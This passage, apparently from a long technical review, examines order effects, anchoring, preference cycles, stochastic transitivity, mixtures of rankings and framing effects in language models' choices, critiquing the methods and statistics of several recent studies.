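That inference fails because later layers can ignore or cancel part of a hidden state. A network whose last layer outputs "7" for every question satisfies the theorem's assumptions, yet its answers carry no information about any anchor. A more useful network could keep the anchor in a part of the hidden state that later layers use only when the anchor is relevant. The argument also doesn't depend on the mask, since a network without one would still attend to the anchor.

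The paper multiplies 32 layers by an average attention weight of 0.05 and by 2 nats of information to get a minimum of 3.2 nats. But each question in its experiment has two possible anchors, one low and one high, so the answer can carry at most 0.69 nats about which one the model saw, the same as a fair coin toss. Although the paper describes 3.2 nats as an order-of-magnitude estimate, it can't be a minimum because it exceeds this limit. The formula counts the same information again in every layer.

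In the experiment, Wu, Guo and Yiu gave each of 12 models 200 estimation questions, with the anchor in one of eight sentences. They list anchoring rates for six of the models:

| Model | Anchoring rate |
| --- | --- |
| Mistral-Large | 38.4% |
| Claude-3 | 38.7% |
| GPT-4 | 42.3% |
| Gemini-1.5 | 44.1% |
| Command-R+ | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 51.2% |

Earlier anchors had larger effects. An exponential decline with position fitted the data better (R² = 0.89) than a power law (0.81) or a straight line (0.74). It also predicted a rate of 40.1% for Mistral-Large, which was not used in the fitting.

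Anchoring was common in this experiment and depended on position, but there was no comparison without a mask, so the results don't show that the mask caused it. The exponential curve comes from an extra assumption about how attention declines with distance, not from the theorems. All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

The paper's human evidence also has a problem. The paper predicts that placing the anchor before the background information, instead of after it, will change people's anchoring by 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations, and it reports an observed effect of 0.52. But the means and standard deviations it gives imply an effect of about 0.79, which is outside the predicted range.

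A better reason to expect some anchoring from a good program is that, in ordinary text, a number next to a question is often a clue to the answer. A model that is unsure of the answer may do well on average by moving its estimate towards such numbers, but do badly when an experimenter plants a misleading one. As with decoys, the cause would be limited knowledge, regardless of which attention mask the model uses.

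### The cost of removing order effects

The third theorem in *Bias by Necessity* shows that averaging a model's probabilities over every possible order of the options gives a result that can't depend on the original order. With k options this takes k! passes, which is 2 for two options, 120 for five and more than 3.6 million for ten. Averaging over a random sample of orders can take fewer passes but leaves some error. By the paper's formula, reducing the typical error to one percentage point takes up to 2,500 passes, or 100 if the standard deviation between orders is ten points.

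The theorem is correct about this method, but other methods need fewer passes. A program can put the options in alphabetical order before the model receives them. Every original order then produces the same prompt, so a single pass gives the same probabilities. *IJev* (2026) describes this method and another, in which the model scores each option alone and the program sorts by score. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) adds a second stage, in which the model compares the few options with the best separate scores, and each of them appears in every position. The result doesn't depend on the original order, and the number of passes stays small.

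Averaging over the rotations of a list of k options takes only k passes, but it is exact only for two options, because longer lists have orders that are not rotations of each other. In *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), about one in ten of the four-option questions that got the same answer in all four rotations got different answers within another set of four orders. Testing random orders also misses unstable answers. In *Maya a1* (2026), trying two random orders revealed 77% of the unstable answers among questions with three options, but only 48% among those with twelve.

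### What sorting doesn't cure

Sorting makes the order constant without removing the model's position bias. In the earlier example, the fast train's win rate was 70% when it came second and 45% when it came first. Alphabetical sorting always puts "fast train" before "slow train", so the win rate is 45% whichever order the options were given in. If someone renames the slow train "economy train", the fast train moves to second place and its win rate rises to 70%, assuming that the new name has no other effect. Sorting has turned the order effect into a framing effect, because the result now depends on what the options are called. Averaging the two orders would give 57.5% under either name.

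Preference cycles can also remain after sorting. If a model answers "A" whenever two options are close, sorting makes it choose whichever comes first alphabetically, which can create a cycle among near-ties, as with the walnut, the pear and the apple. Sorting also doesn't remove the effect of an anchor, and it isn't possible when a model has to accept or reject each option before seeing the next.

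A network could avoid order effects by sorting the options internally. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified masked transformer, given a shuffled list and a description of the shuffle, can't restore the original list in its hidden states, however many layers it has. Some item would have to move to an earlier position, which the mask prevents. Two layers are enough if the network has no mask, or if the input ends with blank "scratch" tokens where it can write the restored list. The proof covers only networks made entirely of attention layers, and it doesn't rule out order-invariant answers, because the last token can combine information from all the options without restoring their order.

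### Attention that ignores the order of options

A network can also treat the options as an unordered set. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024) do this with Set-Based Prompting in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*. They number the tokens of each option from the same starting position and stop options from attending to each other, while letting later tokens attend to all the options. They prove that reordering the options leaves the output unchanged.

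This method keeps the causal mask, because no token attends to a later one. It also satisfies the other assumptions of the primacy theorem, since word order within each option still matters. The theorem therefore holds for a network whose choices have no order effect, which confirms that it doesn't establish a primacy effect in choices.

Set-Based Prompting takes slightly less computation than an ordinary pass and needs no retraining. On multiple-choice questions, models using it mostly scored within the range they achieved under different option orders, although Llama 3 did as badly as under its worst order. One likely reason is that the models had never seen input in this form. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (Brown and McIlroy, 2025) found that training a model on such input significantly improved its accuracy. Labels such as A and B reintroduce an order, so the model has to answer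 with the text of an option.

Wang and colleagues' method, PINE, lets options attend to each other in both directions and assigns their positions by the relevance the network computes for each. PINE raised Llama-3-70B's accuracy at judging pairs of reasoning answers from 79% to 88%. It took about twice as long as ordinary processing for two options and eight times as long for 20 documents, although the code was not optimised.

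*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) fine-tunes the network for the new format. On a four-option test, an ordinary fine-tuned Gemma 2B answered 55% of the questions correctly on average, but only 24% correctly in every order. The order-invariant version answered 58% correctly in every order. Across five models and four tests, order-invariant versions beat ordinary ones in 18 of 20 comparisons with random orders. With a single pass, they also beat a majority vote over many orders in 16 of 20. Exact invariance required 32-bit precision, because less precise arithmetic gives slightly different results when the order of additions changes.

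| Method | Cost for k options | Exactly order-invariant? | Retraining needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging over all orders | k! passes | Yes | No |
| Averaging over rotations | k passes | Only for two options | No |
| Alphabetical sorting | 1 pass | Yes | No |
| Set-Based Prompting | Slightly less than 1 ordinary pass | Yes | No |
| PINE | About 2 times as long for two options, 8 times for 20 documents | Yes | No |
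| Set-LLM | 1 pass at 32-bit precision | Yes | Yes |

### Whether the mask could still force an order effect

The Set-LLM results are strong evidence that a network of a given size doesn't need order effects to do well on multiple-choice questions. But under the definition of "forced", the architecture is part of the machine, so a network with a different mask is a different machine. The best ordinary masked transformer might still have order effects when answering in a single pass.

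This could happen if a model answers better by comparing the second option with the first as it reads. The mask allows that comparison in one direction only, so a model that used it well might answer differently if the options were swapped. Wang and colleagues found that comparing options can help. Llama-3-8B judged reasoning answers with 65% accuracy normally, 73% with attention in both directions and about 56% when the two answers couldn't attend to each other. The models had no training in the new formats, which may account for part of the drop to 56%. Set-LLM also blocks attention between options, and after fine-tuning it did at least as well as ordinary models in most tests. However, its options were short answers that may need little comparison.

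*LightDecision-1* (2026) describes a model that reads options separately and then compares them without any information about their order, so an architecture can compare options and still be exactly invariant to their order. Nobody has proved whether the best single-pass program for an ordinary masked transformer must have an order effect. If the model can generate reasoning tokens, it could use them, much like the scratch tokens in the construction by Alur and colleagues, to rewrite the options in a fixed order before it answers.

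## Repeated choices: telling real cycles from noise, ties and question format

Averaging over both orders of the options removes the order effect from a model's win rates, but the averaged rates can still form a preference cycle. Researchers have to establish that a cycle is a stable feature of the model's choices before they can find out what caused it, because random variation between runs, near-ties and the way a researcher asks for a preference can also produce cycles.

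### Cycles from one noisy ranking

Suppose a model ranks three options A, B and C from best to worst, and follows this ranking on each pair with probability p. A researcher asks about each pair once. The answers form a cycle if the model follows the ranking on A–B and B–C but not on A–C, which has probability p²(1 − p). They also form a cycle if it goes against the ranking on A–B and B–C but follows it on A–C, which has probability p(1 − p)². The total probability of a cycle is therefore p(1 − p).

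| Probability of following the ranking | Chance of a cycle |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

The model has the same ranking in every row, so a falling cycle count may only mean that its answers have become steadier. This complicates comparisons of cycle rates between small and large models. Lowering the sampling temperature can also reduce the count. If A, B and C have fixed scores of 2, 1 and 0, the answers form a cycle 13% of the time at temperature 1 and 3% at temperature 0.5.

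Repeating each question and taking the majority answer reduces the number of cycles caused by noise, but only slowly when preferences are weak. If the model picks the option it prefers with probability p = 0.55, the majority answers form a cycle 24% of the time after 9 runs per pair, 13% after 101 runs, and less than 0.1% after 1,001.

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. In 1969, Amos Tversky reported cycles in people's repeated choices between gambles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, point out that only one of his violations was statistically significant when a later analysis used the correct test. More than a hundred later studies had cited his result as established. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, reanalysed a brain-imaging experiment that had used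 an index of intransitivity to classify 18 of its 30 participants as intransitive. When they fitted statistical models to the same choices, models that allow cycles best described 7 participants, transitive models best described 14, and the other 9 were unclear.

### One reversal, a hundred cycles

Cycle counts can mislead even without noise. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine a chooser who compares items numbered 0 to 101 and prefers the larger number in every pair except one. If 0 beats 2, there is one cycle: 2 beats 1, 1 beats 0, and 0 beats 2. If 0 beats 101 instead, each of the 100 items in between forms a three-item cycle with those two. The second chooser has a hundred times as many three-item cycles as the first, although changing one answer would give either of them a perfect ranking.

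*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) avoids this by counting the fewest answers that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. Both choosers would score 1. *TrustJudge* (2025) instead reports the share of sets of k responses that contain at least one violation. That share tends to rise with k because larger sets contain more triples. If each triple had an independent 5% chance of a violation, about 40% of sets of five would contain at least one.

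### Strong stochastic transitivity

Strong stochastic transitivity is a more demanding test that depends on the size of the win rates. Suppose a model chooses the slow train over the middle one in 70% of runs, and the middle one over the fast one in 80%. To pass, it must choose the slow train over the fast one in at least 80% of runs, the larger of the two rates. A rate of 75% would fail, even though the win rates don't form a cycle.

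This condition holds if every option has a fixed score, independent random noise from the same distribution is added to each score, and each choice goes to the option with the higher total. The win rate then depends only on the gap between the two fixed scores, and a larger gap never lowers it. The gap between the slow train and the fast one is the sum of the two smaller gaps, so the win rate for that pair can't be lower than for either of the other two pairs.

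A chooser with a consistent ranking can still violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a traveller chooses between a slow train at €39 (A), the same slow train at €40 (B), and a fast train at €70 (C). The traveller takes A over B 99% of the time, B over C 52% of the time, and A over C 54% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 99% for A over C. But the ranking A, B, C agrees with all three majorities, and the percentages make sense because the first comparison is easy and the other two are hard. Any misjudgement of the slow journey affects A and B equally, so the noise isn't independent.

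A violation is therefore evidence against a single ranking with independent, identical noise, but not against single rankings in general. The terminology can be confusing because *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses "random utility model" for the version with independent, identical noise, while economists also use the term for models in which the options' values vary together. This broader model has been known since 1960 to be equivalent to a mixture of rankings, as *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) notes. The mixture that the 2026 paper offers as an alternative to random utility is therefore a random utility model in the economists' sense.

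### The test on seven models

The 2026 study tested seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four sets of 50 items. The models had to say which of two jokes was funnier, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The fourth set came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. Each model saw all 1,225 pairs in each set, in both orders and with four wordings of the instructions.

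Sampling error alone causes some violations, so the researchers estimated how many to expect. They calculated each item's Borda count, which is its average win rate against all the others. They fitted a curve of any shape that never falls to predict the win rate in a pair from the difference between the two Borda counts. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from the curve and compared the number of violations in them with the number in the real data. The method assumes that differences in Borda counts can stand in for differences in scores, which is only approximately true.

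The real violations were significantly larger in nearly every combination of model and task. They were still larger when the researchers analysed each of the eight combinations of wording and order separately, so pooling can't be the whole explanation. The excess varied widely. Its median was 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, which is statistically detectable but trivial, and 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

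The control for labels is weaker than the other two. Each option was labelled with a random letter, but according to the paper's pseudocode, the program drew the two letters once per pair and kept them for every wording and order. If a model favours K over T, the item labelled K gets the same advantage in every run. Repetition can't average out this bias, which can look exactly like a structured inconsistency. The researchers didn't test for it separately.

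### How several rankings can produce a cycle

Pooled choices can form a cycle even when each one follows a consistent ranking, as with the three rankings of trains. Regenwetter and colleagues give an example in which the ranking changes for a good reason. A student offers his adviser two meeting places at a time, out of an alumni centre (A), a business library (B) and a coffee shop (C). She always picks the one nearer to where she has just taught:

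| Day | Ranking by distance | A or B | B or C | A or C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| Wednesday | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| Friday | C, A, B | A | C | C |

Overall, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each.

Mixtures of rankings can't produce just any set of win rates. If 90% of the rankings put A over B and 90% put B over C, at least 80% must do both, and those rankings also put A over C. In general,

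P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

This is called the triangle inequality. Suppose a second adviser chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 70% of the time. These rates don't form a cycle, yet no mixture of rankings could produce them. The inequality also means that when all three win rates in a cycle are equal, a mixture can explain them only up to two thirds, which is the first adviser's rate.

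A model that mixes several rankings can give one user inconsistent answers. If it draws a new ranking for each question, and the three rankings above are equally likely, its answers to the three pairwise questions form a cycle a third of the time, compared with a quarter if it answered by coin toss. Its answers are guaranteed to be consistent only if it keeps to one ranking throughout the conversation.

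### Mixtures fitted to models' choices

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* fits a mixture of up to five lists of scores to each model's choices in a task. For each comparison, the mixture draws one list at random, according to the lists' weights, and then either tosses a coin or chooses by score. An "effective count" summarises the weights, so that two lists with equal weights count as 2, while two with weights of 90% and 10% count as 1.4.

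| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

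An asterisk marks a fit that converged poorly. The highest counts are also uncertain, because they are close to the limit of five and the method was less reliable at recovering five lists from artificial data.

The best evidence for the mixtures is that they predict choices not used to fit them. When the researchers left out a fifth of the pairs at a time, the mixture usually predicted the missing win rates at least as well as a single list did, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine. A preference for one letter over another in a particular pair wouldn't help predict other pairs, so these gains suggest that some of the inconsistency comes from the items themselves. However, the researchers compared the mixture only with single lists. A single ranking with correlated noise might have predicted the win rates just as well, and the researchers acknowledge that their method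 can't separate the two.

The mixtures also don't explain some of the violations. A single list satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, but all nine combinations with an effective count of about 1 fail the test. For example, OLMo 3 7B on half-lives has a count of 1.00 and one of the largest excesses, 7.7 percentage points.

In other cases, the count may be too high. The fit pools all wordings and orders, so a model with one stable ranking for each wording would appear to have several rankings. Because the models were shown one pair at a time, the data can't show whether a model keeps the same ranking throughout a conversation.

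### A more direct test of mixtures

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found less support for mixtures. They showed five models pairs of short descriptions, such as a boy setting traps for stray cats and a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike, and asked which was morally worse. Each set contained seven kinds of wrongdoing, which made 21 pairs. They tested each model on six sets in both orders, for 60 tests in total. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so there was no sampling error.

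A single ranking agreed with the majority answer on every pair in 36 of the 60 tests. This is far above chance, since only 0.24% of the possible patterns of answers over seven items are transitive. In 8 tests, the model also followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, and 6 of those were from GPT-5.2. A mixture of rankings fitted only 13 of the 60 tests.

This is a strict standard. If a model prefers A to B and B to C with 99% probability each, a mixture requires it to prefer A to C with at least 98% probability, so a model that does so with 97% probability fails. The results show that mixtures rarely describe models' choices exactly, but they could still approximate them well.

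The researchers then averaged each model's probabilities over the 12 tests. After averaging, four of the five models appeared to have a single ranking, and the same four fitted a mixture. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual test. Pooling made inconsistent answers look consistent here, whereas in the adviser's case it created a cycle out of consistent rankings. An average of mixtures is itself a mixture, so if the data from every test fit one, the averaged data will too, but the averaged data can also fit when data from individual tests don't. This is another reason to be cautious about lists fitted to pooled choices.

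Single-token answers also give little reason to expect a mixture of rankings, because the network computes one probability for each prompt and doesn't draw a ranking. Suppose a model has the adviser's win rates, two thirds on each pair, at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the rates rise to 80%, which no mixture of rankings can produce. Answers to three separate questions then form a cycle 52% of the time instead of 33%, and this share approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Lowering the temperature therefore removes cycles that come from one noisy ranking but strengthens cycles in the win rates themselves, so researchers can use it as a simple test to tell the two apart.

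A model that reasons before answering can, by chance, consider different things in different runs. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off, while the mixture study included reasoning models, which may explain part of the disagreement. It can't explain all of the disagreement, because Qwen 2.5 14B answered without reasoning and still had an effective count of 4.48 on half-lives.

### Is a mixture a limit or an inheritance?

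*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* suggests that models inherit several rankings from the many people who wrote their training text and gave feedback in post-training. Describing people's choices in the Moral Machine also took more than one ranking. The main one, with a weight of 59%, favors children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favors people of high status. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembles the main human one. Gemma 3 12B's rankings resemble neither of these human rankings, so its inconsistency doesn't look like a copy of human disagreement.

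Inheritance is an even less natural explanation for factual questions. Denver is the 19th largest US city. DeepSeek-R1 14B puts it third in two of its lists, which have a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main list. People who write about cities don't form groups that disagree about Denver's size. The paper attributes such cases to persistent confusion about particular items, which is a limit in the model's knowledge. A lack of knowledge doesn't always produce several lists, though. The paper suggests that models with very little knowledge of half-lives may produce a single uninformative ranking.

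The number of lists doesn't follow from a model's size either. Gemma 4 31B has one list for moral choices and about three for jokes. On city populations, Gemma 3 12B has one list and two slightly larger models have about three. Limited resources could still matter depending on how difficult the task is, but these counts don't isolate that effect because the models also differ in their training.

A true mixture would usually be a contingent inconsistency, whatever its origin. If the score is a sum over separate choices, a mixture's score is the weighted average of the scores its rankings would get on their own, so at least one of those rankings must score as well as the mixture. A program that always used that ranking would have no cycles and would choose no worse, provided it could do so within the same budget. The argument fails if the model is supposed to represent a range of opinions,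 because variety is then part of choosing well.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 repeated choices between gambles. Out of 600 statistical tests, 11 gave substantial evidence against a transitive model, all in versions post-trained as assistants. Among the base models, a mixture of rankings consistently described the choices better than a single ranking did. This at first seems to support inheritance, since models that had absorbed many people's preferences would be expected to choose this way.

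Random answers would give the same result. The researchers pooled both orders of each pair, so if a model always picked the first gamble, each gamble would win 50% of the time. A mixture can easily produce rates around 50%, and small deviations still fit it. The same deviations can make the majority choices form a cycle, which counts against a single ranking. The test therefore favours a mixture even when a model has no preferences. The failures in the assistant versions are better evidence that post-training can matter, but there were only 11, and 7 of them came from one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct.

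### What happens when models can decline to choose

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in pairs. The models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing a value. The share of these neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models.

A forced-choice prompt leaves almost no sign of this. Wasson and colleagues told models to respond only with a number, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes gave words such as "both" or "neither" some probability, but never more than 0.074%. The low figure shows that the model followed the format instruction, but it is weak evidence of whether the model had a preference.

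An answer of "depends" may reflect a tie between two options, the right response to an abstract question about truthfulness and privacy, or a cautious habit from post-training. Mahajan and colleagues also gave the models concrete dilemmas, which supply some of the missing context. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly made a choice, but versions of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, so a lack of context can't account for every neutral answer.

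When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between its ranking of the values in the abstract questions and the ranking implied by its choices in the dilemmas was about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers to the abstract questions but still had to choose in the dilemmas, which suggests that forced answers to close comparisons had been adding noise. When models could give neutral answers in both settings, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because too few decisive answers remained. Allowing ties may therefore remove false cycles, but also most of the data needed to find real ones.

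Near-ties also help explain why a model can look consistent in one test and inconsistent in another. Buchanan and Foster found that irrelevant changes to a menu affected the strength of models' preferences more than their direction, so the instability was visible only when the options were close. A model that is sensitive to presentation may therefore show no cycles when it strongly prefers some options to others. If cycles come only from true ties, a fixed tie-breaking rule would remove them without any loss.

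Even when ties are allowed, researchers must still decide what counts as a violation. *TrustJudge* counts it as an error if a model calls x and y equal, and y and z equal, but prefers x to z. Yet someone who can taste a difference of two lumps of sugar, but not one, would honestly report this pattern for cups of coffee with one, two and three lumps. The measure in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* also treats the pattern as an error, because it requires ties to be transitive.

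### Scores, choices and prices that disagree

A model might also rate two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 and then contradict those ratings when asked to compare the answers directly. *TrustJudge* calls this score-comparison inconsistency. A coarse scale can contribute to it, since answers of different quality may get the same rating.

Prices allow a finer comparison. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most €60 for the slow train and €80 for the fast one. The tickets cost €40 and €70, so the slow train is worth €20 more than its price and the fast train €10 more. If then asked how much the fast train's price must change to make the two offers equally attractive, the model should answer with a €10 cut. If it answers with a €15 rise, the results of the two methods differ by €25 and favour different trains.

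Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran this kind of audit on six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models read a description of a person's preferences and answered questions about flights, apartments and hotels. The researchers asked each model every question 15 times in separate sessions, then looked for the item values that came closest to reproducing all the average answers.

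They divided the questions into nine groups, one for each combination of a domain and a description of preferences. For five models, no set of values could reproduce the answers in any group, even allowing for sampling error. For Qwen 3.6 27B, this was true of four groups. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

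The audit also compared different ways of estimating the same difference in value:

| Comparison | Significant disagreement | Opposite choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct comparison of two offers against separate maximum prices | 42% to 88% of cases | 2% to 13% of cases |
| Direct comparison of two offers against a sum of intermediate comparisons | 6% to 69% of cases | 0% to 4% of cases |

The ranges cover the six models. The last column counts only cases where each method gave a statistically clear answer. Most disagreements were about how much better one offer was, not which was better. A model could therefore pass a test for cycles and still fail this audit.

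A model that passes more of these tests isn't necessarily more consistent. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest significant disagreements of both types, but also the largest error on hotels. Noisy answers widen the confidence intervals, which can hide a real disagreement. Noise has the opposite effect on cycle counts, where it creates inconsistencies.

Part of the gap between maximum prices and direct comparisons may be reasonable. The audit assumes that an offer's value is the item's value minus its price, which ignores tight budgets. A traveller with only €60 can't pay €80 for a train, however much better it is. Sums of intermediate comparisons avoid this problem because they don't use maximum prices, but they also often disagreed with the direct answer. In a small additional test, the researchers split a change in one feature, such as price or travel time, into 2, 8 or 16 steps. For every model,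 the sum was on average further from the direct answer with 8 or 16 steps than with 2. Rounding at each step could produce this pattern, but the test doesn't establish the cause.

A model that used a fixed formula for value would give matching answers even in separate sessions, so these disagreements are avoidable. The audit can't show whether such a formula would fit the person's preferences as well as the current answers do. Ford and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, so we also don't know which of a model's conflicting answers is closer to what the person wants, or whether people would contradict themselves just as much.

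## Framing experiments: the same choice in different words

Ford and colleagues compared different kinds of question, such as maximum prices and direct choices. A framing experiment keeps the question the same and changes only the description of the options. Many of these experiments follow a problem that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, in which an outbreak threatens 600 people and the reader chooses between two programmes:

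| Wording | Sure option | Gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain | Saves 200 people | One-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody |
| Loss | 400 people die | One-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die |

Under either wording, the sure option leaves 200 people alive and the gamble leaves 200 alive on average. The framing effect is the share of answers choosing the sure option under the gain wording minus the share under the loss wording. A consistent chooser has a framing effect of zero, whether it likes or dislikes gambling.

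*Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023) describes how early chatbots answered this problem. In one response to the loss wording, ChatGPT-3.5 chose the gamble and gave as its reason that 400 certain deaths were worse than a worst case of 600. This reasoning is wrong regardless of the model's risk preference.

A framing experiment tests consistency only if both wordings give the same information, and even the classic problem barely meets this condition. "Saves 200 people" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader might take it to mean at least 200, and might also take "400 people die" to mean at least 400. On those readings, the sure option is better under the gain wording than under the loss wording.

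### The same odds, stated as success or failure

*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to meeting the condition. In one of its prompts, someone is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that the investment will not lead to one. Each statement implies the other. The researchers wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes, used four probabilities for each, and asked seven models to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

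The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases. The rate ranged from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL-235B to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Only 0.63% of cases switched between "yes" and "no". In 92% of the changes, the loss wording moved the advice one step towards caution, from "yes" to "uncertain" or from "uncertain" to "no".

Random variation explains little of this. In a follow-up with three of the models, repeated answers to the same prompt disagreed 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for answers to opposite wordings.

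The probabilities are equivalent, but the wording may be evidence about the person asking. Someone who mentions the chance of failure may be more worried about it, and a sensible adviser might then be more cautious. By Salant and Rubinstein's definition, the wording would be relevant information and not a frame. The prompts don't describe the person's attitude to risk, so there is usually no correct recommendation to check the advice against.

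When the researchers stated both probabilities in one sentence, disagreement fell from 34.2% to 6.7%. This drop was almost guaranteed, because the gain and loss prompts became identical and only variation between runs remained. Like sorting options alphabetically, the method gives users consistent advice without making the model less sensitive to wording. The researchers tested the model more fairly when they kept the two prompts different and instructed it to identify both probabilities before giving advice. Disagreement then fell to 22.8%.

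### A vote described in two ways

*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest shift. Wang and Zhang asked 82 models from 11 families to imagine voting for A or B, where anyone who votes for A survives and anyone who votes for B dies if too few others also vote for B.

The first, personal wording describes what will happen to the reader, who will survive if they choose A, but die if they choose B and fewer than 50% of people do the same. Under the second, collective wording, those who chose B will die if more than 50% of people choose A, and everyone will survive if more than 50% choose B. Each model answered each version 20 times. The models chose B in 4.3% of responses under the personal wording and 68.8% under the collective one.

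| Family | Models tested | Chose B, personal wording | Chose B, collective wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% |

Refusals and unusable answers count as not choosing B in these percentages, which understates the shift for Claude. The Claude models picked A in all 210 usable answers to the personal version and B in all 200 usable answers to the collective one.

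The two versions describe the same outcomes, except that the collective version doesn't cover an exact tie. The personal version states that A is safe, while a reader of the collective version has to infer this from the fact that everyone survives if B wins and only B's voters die if A wins. A model that replies with a single letter may miss the inference, so limited computation could contribute to the shift. Consistent with this, the shift was smaller in models with reasoning switched on.

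Voters also have a good reason to vote differently under the two wordings. If they all read the same wording, it can help them predict each other's votes. Someone who expects the collective wording to attract votes to B can vote for B with less risk. The models' own answers fit this prediction, since B would have won under the collective wording and lost badly under the personal one. The prompts don't say whether other voters see the same text, so a model could reasonably treat the wording as evidence about their votes.

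### Questions with a right answer

A test with right answers can show whether a change of wording makes a model's answers worse. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Framing QA*, using cases from law, medicine and finance, and robot instructions. In one case, a person wants to sue a company whose local branch has closed, and the model has to classify the legal problem, for which the right category is "courts". The questions include "Is this a courts question?", "Is this a consumer question?" and negative versions such as "This is not a courts question, correct?" Some also add a premise that favours one category.

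Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered 52% to 61% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but no model answered every version of even one case correctly.

This zero is less surprising than it sounds. Each case had about 63 yes-or-no versions on average. A model that answered each one correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 63 right in only 53% of cases. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so always answering "yes" would score 50%, and the tested models did only slightly better.

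The multiple-choice questions are more informative. The models answered 48% to 60% of them correctly, and answered every version correctly in 1% to 35% of cases. If their errors had been independent, they would have got every version right in less than one case in a million. The models were therefore consistently right about some cases and made most of their errors on others. Wording may matter most when a model doesn't know the answer.

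The benchmark also doesn't always keep the information the same across versions. One version asks whether the example is a courts question "based on" the person's dissatisfaction with the closed branch, which is different from asking whether the case belongs under "courts". The expected answer is "no" even though the category is right, because that reason doesn't support it. The negative questions are ambiguous, since "no" in reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?" could mean either that it is one or that it isn't.

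### How many answers would any rewording change?

Even a neutral paraphrase changes some of a model's answers. A researcher who wants to measure the effect of a particular framing therefore needs to know how many answers would have changed anyway. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, measured this with a paraphrase baseline. They collected about 24,000 dilemmas, including moral choices, medical emergencies and US Supreme Court cases, and reworded them in three ways:

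- Value framing retells the situation so that it emphasises values favouring one option.
- Time framing describes one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as long-term.
- Vivid framing describes one option in more concrete and active language.

The baseline paraphrased each dilemma by translating it into another language and back. A flip occurs when the model's majority answer to the reworded dilemma over ten runs differs from its majority answer to the original.

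| Framing | Flips with framing, three main models | Flips with paraphrase, same models | Average difference, six model families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value | 36% to 47% | 18% to 22% | 0.213 |
| Time | 23% to 38% | 16% to 23% | 0.086 |
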